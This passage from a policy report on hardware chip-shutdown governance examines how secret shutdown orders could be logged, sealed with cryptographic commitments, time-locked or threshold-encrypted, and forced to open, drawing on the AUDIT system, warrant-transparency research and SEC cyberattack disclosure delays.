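If a government insists on keeping some shutdowns secret, the secrecy should expire automatically after a short time. In the earlier example, a culprit disabled the chips of five owners, one owner a month. If each order could stay secret for six months, the culprit would finish before the public learned of the first. If secrecy lasted 72 hours, the first order would be public almost a month before the second, so secrecy would barely help the culprit. A sudden shutdown of all five owners' chips could still cause three days of confusion, although nobody could hide that 200,000 chips had stopped.

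Seventy-two hours of secrecy would be enough to avoid warning a target in most cases. It would not protect an informant, and it might be too short for a negotiation with a hostile state, since Kennedy needed six days in the Cuban missile crisis. An independent court could extend the secrecy in those cases, preferably only for the details.

Expiry dates often fail because officials can renew them. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. In late 2020, India limited each internet suspension order to 15 days, but a state can issue a new order when one expires.

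To make renewal harder, each chip could record the last unpublished order it carried out and reject another for 90 days. When the 72 hours ended, the chip would start working again unless it received proof that the authority had published the order. The authority could then keep owner 7's chips off for longer only by telling the public. If an official let the deadline pass, both the shutdown and the secrecy would end. A smuggler who had not been caught by then would also regain use of the chips, so the authority would need to send police within the three days.

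## Sealed entries that are published later

A government that insists on secrecy can log a shutdown as a sealed entry instead of leaving it out. The public sees immediately that an order exists and when its contents will be published, but can't read them until then. Most of the useful research concerns a similar problem that courts face with secret orders for people's emails.

### Committing to an order without revealing it

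A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes a message without revealing it. The authority writes the order *m*, picks a random number *r* and publishes

*c* = H(*m* ‖ *r*)

To open the seal, the authority publishes *m* and *r*, and anyone can hash them and check that the result matches *c*. A good commitment is hiding, so *c* reveals nothing about the order, and binding, so the authority can't later open *c* as a different order.

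The random number stops an outsider from hashing every possible order and looking for a match. With 20 owners and three kinds of command (disable, throttle and revoke), there are only 60 orders to try. Adding 14 possible expiry dates would raise the total to only 840. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) adds a random string of 256 bits, so an outsider would have to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> values for each possible order. The authority needs a new *r* every time, or two identical orders would have the same commitment.

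The commitment is binding because nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash. The authority therefore has to fix its stated reason when it publishes the hash. If it shut down an owner's chips for political reasons and discovered a smuggling case a month later, it could not claim that smuggling was the original reason.

A chip can still require proof of publication before it obeys a sealed order. The authority sends it *m* and *r* along with the proof, and the chip checks that they produce the *c* in the log. The chip's owner could normally read *m* and *r* too, and could open the seal by publishing them unless a secrecy order forbade it. The authority could prevent this by encrypting the order so that only the chip could read it, but then the owner would not know whether the chips had failed or somebody had stopped them. It would be better to require a readable copy for the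 owner.

The authority can keep parts of an entry from the owner by making a separate commitment for each field, with its own random number. It can then open the fields at different times. For a raid on a smuggler's warehouse, it might publish the number of chips at once, the chip IDs after three days and the evidence after the trial. The chip needs only the fields it checks, so the smuggler would not receive the one that names an informant.

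*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a similar method with the roles reversed. AI developers would store hashes of their chips' memory at random moments and show an auditor the matching data later. Regulators might receive the developers' logs only after a set delay, so developers would worry less about leaking their latest secrets.

### AUDIT, a system for secret court orders

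The closest system built so far is AUDIT, which Frankle and colleagues designed at MIT for American court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. In 2016 Google received 27,850 such requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders and forbid the companies to disclose them, so that suspects don't find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to lift many of these seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order, listing facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

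AUDIT replaces the cover sheet with entries in an append-only log:

| Who posts | What they post |
|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, the date the seal ends and, optionally, facts from the cover sheet |
| Law enforcement agency | A commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request matches a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that the order covers that data |

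The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the order except that the claim is true. The implemented version can prove three kinds of claim: that someone knows a commitment's contents and could open it, that two commitments have the same contents, and that a commitment has the same contents as one of up to 1,000 others, without revealing which one. An agency could use the third kind to show that a judge had approved its request without revealing which judge or when.

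For chips, a court could post a sealed approval and the authority could post a sealed order, with a proof that both name the same owner. The public would then know that a court had approved this particular shutdown, but not whose chips it covered.

AUDIT also produces statistics through multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. For example, a judge who has issued 14 orders splits 14 into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of 12 regional appeals courts. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it has received from all the judges, and the 12 sums add up to the national total. As long as at least one appeals court keeps its numbers secret, nobody can work out how many orders any one judge issued. With more work, the courts can also answer questions such as how many of them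 ordered data from Google more than ten times.

If several governments could each shut down chips, they could use multiparty computation to publish the total number of chips under sealed orders without telling each other about their separate operations. A single authority wouldn't need this, because it could count its own sealed orders.

The running costs were modest even in 2018:

| Task | Measured cost |
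|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | 0.34 seconds |
| Adding up a total for 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Counting how many of about 250 judges passed a threshold | Tens of minutes |

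The tests used made-up data and ran every court on one 16-core computer, so they did not include real network delays. The files needed to create proofs took up about a gigabyte. None of this would be a problem for an authority that issues 50 orders a year.

Setting up the proof system requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could later forge proofs of false claims. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several respected institutions generate the numbers jointly, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its part. A command log's witnesses in five countries would be natural candidates.

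AUDIT assumes that judges post their orders honestly, though they may forget to unseal them. If an agency and a company colluded, they could post nothing, and nobody would notice unless the data turned up in court. A chip that rejects unpublished commands would largely prevent this, because the authority could not shut it down without posting an entry.

Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* had earlier proposed similar proofs for intelligence surveillance, where the court's interpretation of the law may itself be secret. AUDIT was still a proof of concept when MIT News reported, in *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, that the team hoped to develop a prototype with individual federal judges.

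### Warrants that work only after publication

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) proposes a way to give police access to encrypted messages. Security experts fear that someone would steal or misuse the key that allows such access. In the proposed design, police cannot use a judge's warrant until they activate it by posting information about it on a public ledger.

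Everyone agrees in advance on a few rules, which the design treats as mathematical functions. A policy function determines whether a warrant is allowed, for example by limiting the number of targets. A transparency function determines how much of the warrant the public sees, and a scope function determines which messages the warrant covers.

When someone sends a message, their software fetches the latest posting from the ledger and encrypts the message twice. The recipient can open one copy. The police can open the other only if they had activated a warrant covering that message before it was sent. To open messages sent before the warrant existed, Green and colleagues need extractable witness encryption, an exotic tool in which a proof that some statement is true acts as the key. They show that any such system for past messages would imply a form of this tool, and they note that a version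 that works for all statements is unlikely to exist. They stress that they are testing what is possible and don't propose to deploy the system.

Chip shutdowns are the easier case, since an order always comes before the shutdown. A chip also has hardware that can check the rules directly, so it doesn't need the double encryption. The policy function would still be useful. Suppose the law says that sealed orders may never cover more than 1% of the fleet (10,000 chips) at one time. The authority could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its new order keeps the total below the limit, and chips would reject the order without it. The authority could then use a sealed order to shut down 5,000 smuggled chips, but not owner 7's 40,000. Producing the proof would require adding up the chips in every open seal, so it would probably take more computation than the simple comparisons in AUDIT.

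Any such rule works only if the entry is already in the log. Treitz proves that even honest certificate logs guarantee this only after the merge delay has passed, so a sealed order needs an inclusion proof just as an open one does.

### Making sure the seal opens

Opening a commitment requires *r*. If the authority loses or deletes *r*, nobody can prove what the order said unless the owner kept a copy.

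The simplest rule is for a statute to set the date on which the authority must publish *m* and *r*. Because the log shows this date, monitors can list every overdue seal, which no one could do for the court orders that worried Judge Smith. But the authority may ignore the date or get the law changed. One remedy is to stop accepting new sealed orders while an old one is overdue. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that lets police identify suspects, includes a related principle that it must be possible to revoke an agency's access if the agency abuses it.

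Alternatively, the authority could encrypt *m* and *r*, put the encrypted copy in the log and divide the decryption key among a group. To let any three of nine key-holders decrypt the entry, the authority draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, so three holders can find the key together, while two learn nothing about it. Requiring more than three holders takes a curve of higher degree.

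It is hard to choose how many holders should be needed to open the seal. If any three of nine can open it, three who are bribed, hacked or indiscreet can expose an informant, but a government would need seven to refuse in order to keep it closed. If seven are needed, a government can keep the order secret forever with only three loyal holders. Requiring five of nine balances these dangers, provided the holders live in several countries. The authority could also put gibberish in the encrypted copy. The chip can detect this if it receives the numbers used in the encryption, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the log.

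Time-lock encryption needs no key-holders. The authority hides the key behind a calculation with a known number of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up. The usual calculation is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The authority knows the prime factors of *n*, which let it skip to the answer and so make the puzzle quickly.

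It is hard to predict how quickly future hardware will complete the steps. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle of this kind that was meant to last about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after running an ordinary processor for roughly three and a half years. If a sealed order were meant to stay secret for 30 days, a smuggler with hardware ten times faster than expected could read it after 3 days. A large enough quantum computer could factor *n* and open the order almost immediately.

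A newer kind of time lock uses a public service that signs the number of each time period as it arrives. Anyone can encrypt a message so that a future signature will unlock it. The League of Entropy, a group of organizations that includes Cloudflare, runs such a service. The timing is exact, but the members are another group of key-holders. Enough of them acting together could produce the signature early, and if the service closed before the signature was due, the message would stay encrypted.

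| Method | How it could open too early | How it could fail to open |
|---|---|---|
| Date set by law | An official leaks the contents | The authority refuses, or has lost *r* |
| Five of nine key-holders | Five collude or lose their shares to a thief | Five refuse or disappear |
| Time-lock puzzle | Someone has faster hardware | Nobody does the computing |
| Public time service | Enough members sign early | The service closes |

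It would probably work best to set a legal date for the authority to unseal an entry and have the key-holders unseal it a few days later if the authority has not. A time-lock puzzle suits only secrets that would do little harm if they came out early, so it is unsuitable for the names of informants.

### The delay for cyberattacks on public companies

American securities law already has a timed seal. Since December 2023, a company listed in the United States has had to report a serious cyberattack publicly within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The duty is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies announce major events. Guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) explain how the government can postpone the report:

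| Delay | Maximum length | Who approves it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | Attorney General | Substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Second | 30 more days | Attorney General | The risk continues |
| Third | 60 more days | Attorney General | Extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security |
| Any further delay | No fixed limit | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), if the Attorney General says it is necessary | The SEC considers each request |

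A company or a government agency can ask for a delay through the FBI. The Justice Department then considers whether publishing the news would be dangerous, a stricter test than whether the attack itself was dangerous. Acceptable reasons include a flaw with no known fix, a confidential source and a planned operation against the attackers. All three have close parallels in chip shutdowns. The Attorney General can also delay just some of the facts, such as how the attackers got in, and let the company publish the rest. If the danger passes, the delay can end early.

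It is unclear how often the government has used this power. Matthew Olsen, then the official in charge of these decisions, said the department had delayed reports "on a number of occasions" but gave no figure (Ervine 2024, *Cybersecurity*). Some cases became public when the companies reported them. AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs (Friedman 2024, *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval*). The theft affected nearly all its customers, and the company told them on July 12, 84 days later. The network security company F5 (2025) said the department had approved a delay for it on September 12, 2025, and it announced its break-in about a month later.

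Banks want to end the duty to report. In the *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident* (2025), the securities industry group SIFMA and four banking associations called the delay procedure "complex and narrow" and argued that it interferes with investigations. They added that ransomware gangs use the threat of disclosure to extort victims. The same groups repeated the request in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). The rule was still in use in June 2026, when River Financial Corp filed a report under it, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide.

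A law on sealed shutdowns could copy Item 1.05's written findings, partial delays and grounds that narrow with each extension, but it should differ in at least two ways. First, the log should show that an entry is sealed and when the seal ends, whereas investors don't know when an Item 1.05 disclosure has been delayed. Second, the decision should not be left to the Attorney General, who belongs to the same government that wants the delay. That may be tolerable for a corporate cyberattack, since the government is usually not the culprit, but the government might be the culprit in a covert seizure.

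### A sealed order from day 0 to day 30

Suppose the authority secretly orders owner 7's 40,000 chips to stop, and the law allows a first seal of 30 days. Each order lasts at most 14 days, and a court must confirm it within 72 hours.

| Day | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority logs a sealed order as entry 1,001, and the chips stop | A sealed entry that opens on day 30, and trouble at owner 7 |
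| 3 | A court confirms the order | A court has confirmed entry 1,001 |
| 7 | The chips have been off for a week | Weekly license requests have fallen from 1,000,000 to 960,000, and all the missing ones are owner 7's |
| 14 | The authority seals a second order to keep the chips off | A second sealed entry |
| 28 | It seals a third | A third sealed entry |
| 30 | It publishes the contents of all three | Everything except any fields that stay sealed longer |

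By day 30 the owner has lost 28.8 million chip-hours, worth about $58 million at the $2 rental price assumed earlier. The renewals on days 14 and 28 must keep the original opening date, or each would restart the 30-day period.

The mathematics keeps the contents secret for the whole month, but most outsiders would guess them on the first afternoon. Suppose each of the 60 possible orders is equally likely, and that disabling or revoking causes a visible outage while throttling does not. Suppose too that each owner has an unrelated major outage one day in 200. If the authority logs a sealed order and owner 7 is the only owner to go dark that day, the two explanations compare as follows:

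- The order stopped owner 7's chips: 2/60, or 0.0333.
- The order throttled somebody, and owner 7's outage is a coincidence: 20/60 × 1/200, or 0.0017.

The probability that the order stopped owner 7 is therefore 0.0333 / (0.0333 + 0.0017), or about 95%. The local utility would also see demand drop by up to 60 megawatts.

Hiding the target better would weaken the log in other ways. The authority could remove owners' names from the license records, but monitors need those names to notice when an owner stops renewing. It could also tell owner 7 to keep requesting licenses. The owner would then help conceal its own shutdown, and its idle chips would accumulate unused licenses.

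A seal works much better for the 5,000 smuggled chips in a foreign warehouse, because they have no public customers and few people would notice if they stopped. Sealing therefore protects the kind of operation with the best claim to secrecy, but largely fails to hide an attack on a well-known company. Throttling is the exception because it causes no obvious outage. If a sealed order made a large owner's chips run at half speed, the owner could be losing its business while everyone else blamed its engineers. The type of command should therefore stay public, even though this lets an outsider narrow the list of possible orders from 60 to 20.

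The number of sealed entries also reveals information. If the authority seals five orders a year at random times, three would fall in the same week by chance in only about one week in 7,000. Smugglers who saw three in a week would suspect a crackdown and move their chips. Frankle and colleagues discuss a similar problem in places with little crime, where news that a local judge has approved surveillance might alert a gang. They suggest that judges sign as anonymous members of a larger group of courts.

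The authority could instead log one sealed entry every day at noon, and most of these entries would be empty. Smugglers would learn nothing from the daily entry, but an urgent order might have to wait almost 24 hours. The public would also be unable to count the real orders until the seals opened, unless the authority proved each month how many entries were real.

### Whether seals would become permanent

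The main objection to sealed entries is that officials would seal everything and renew the seals forever. An unnecessary seal does an official no harm, but opening an entry could end the official's career if it gets an informant killed. The forgotten court orders suggest that seals can become permanent even when nobody intends it.

Public counts are the easiest defense to implement. The log can show how many seals are open, how old each one is and how often the authority has renewed it. If 5 of 50 orders were sealed one year and 40 of 50 the next, a legislature would know that something had changed. But it might not act, and it could not tell from the counts which seals were justified.

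A cap on renewals is stronger if it has no exceptions. The 120 days under Item 1.05 are not a firm cap, because the SEC can extend them. An official could also get around a cap by letting one order lapse and sealing a new one against the same owner. The 90-day wait suggested earlier for unpublished orders would prevent this, as long as it did not apply to renewals that kept the old opening date. But even a firm cap of 120 days would be far too long. If a culprit disabled one owner's chips every 30 days, the first order would be unsealed just as the fifth owner's chips were disabled. With a 30-day cap, it would be unsealed when the culprit had reached only the second owner's chips.

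An outside judge could refuse unjustified seals and, unlike the public, could see the evidence. But the judge would usually hear only from the authority. Frankle and colleagues relay Judge Smith's complaint that surveillance orders hardly ever reach a higher court, because the targets don't know about them, companies save money by cooperating, and agencies don't want to risk an unfavorable precedent. As a result, the judges who issue these orders get almost no guidance. The owner of disabled chips at least knows about the order, so the law should let the owner contest the seal as well as the shutdown. For targets who cannot appear, such as a smuggler abroad, the court could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue for unsealing the entry.

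Chips could also resume work when a seal expires unless they received proof of publication, the same rule as for the 72-hour exemption. Officials who forgot to publish would lose the shutdown, so they would probably rarely forget. This defense doesn't rely on a judge or a legislature, but it stops working once the authority no longer needs the shutdown. For example, if owner 7 gave in to a political demand on day 10 and got its chips back, the authority could keep the entry sealed without losing anything. The key-holders would be needed in that case.

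These defenses make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. A reasonable law might allow one 30-day seal on an order's contents. An outside judge could extend the seal once, for the evidence and sources only, and the chips could resume if the authority missed the first date. Some informants would need protection for decades, so a few evidence fields would stay sealed that long, but the public would still know which owner had lost how many chips, and under what law.

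### Punishing later or resisting now

A sealed entry is good evidence for a trial because it records the order, the official's name and the stated reason before anyone knows how the affair will end, and a court can check all three later. Deadlines for suing should run from the date the entry is unsealed, since the customers of a company whose chips were disabled can hardly challenge an order they cannot read.

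Delayed publication does much less to stop a seizure that is under way. If every seal opened only after the last shutdown, and opponents ignored the sealed entries until then, detection would become nearly certain, but the culprit's chance of success would stay at 70%, as in the secret plan. In the earlier model, the attempt would still be worth +56, compared with −2 under a log that everyone could read immediately.

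Opponents can act sooner if the seal covers less. Suppose the authority states openly in entry 1,001 that it has disabled 40,000 chips, names the responsible official, and seals only the owner's identity and the reasons. The other 19 owners would know on day 0 that someone had lost 4% of the fleet. If a second entry for 40,000 chips appeared a month later, they could together demand an explanation without waiting for either seal to open.
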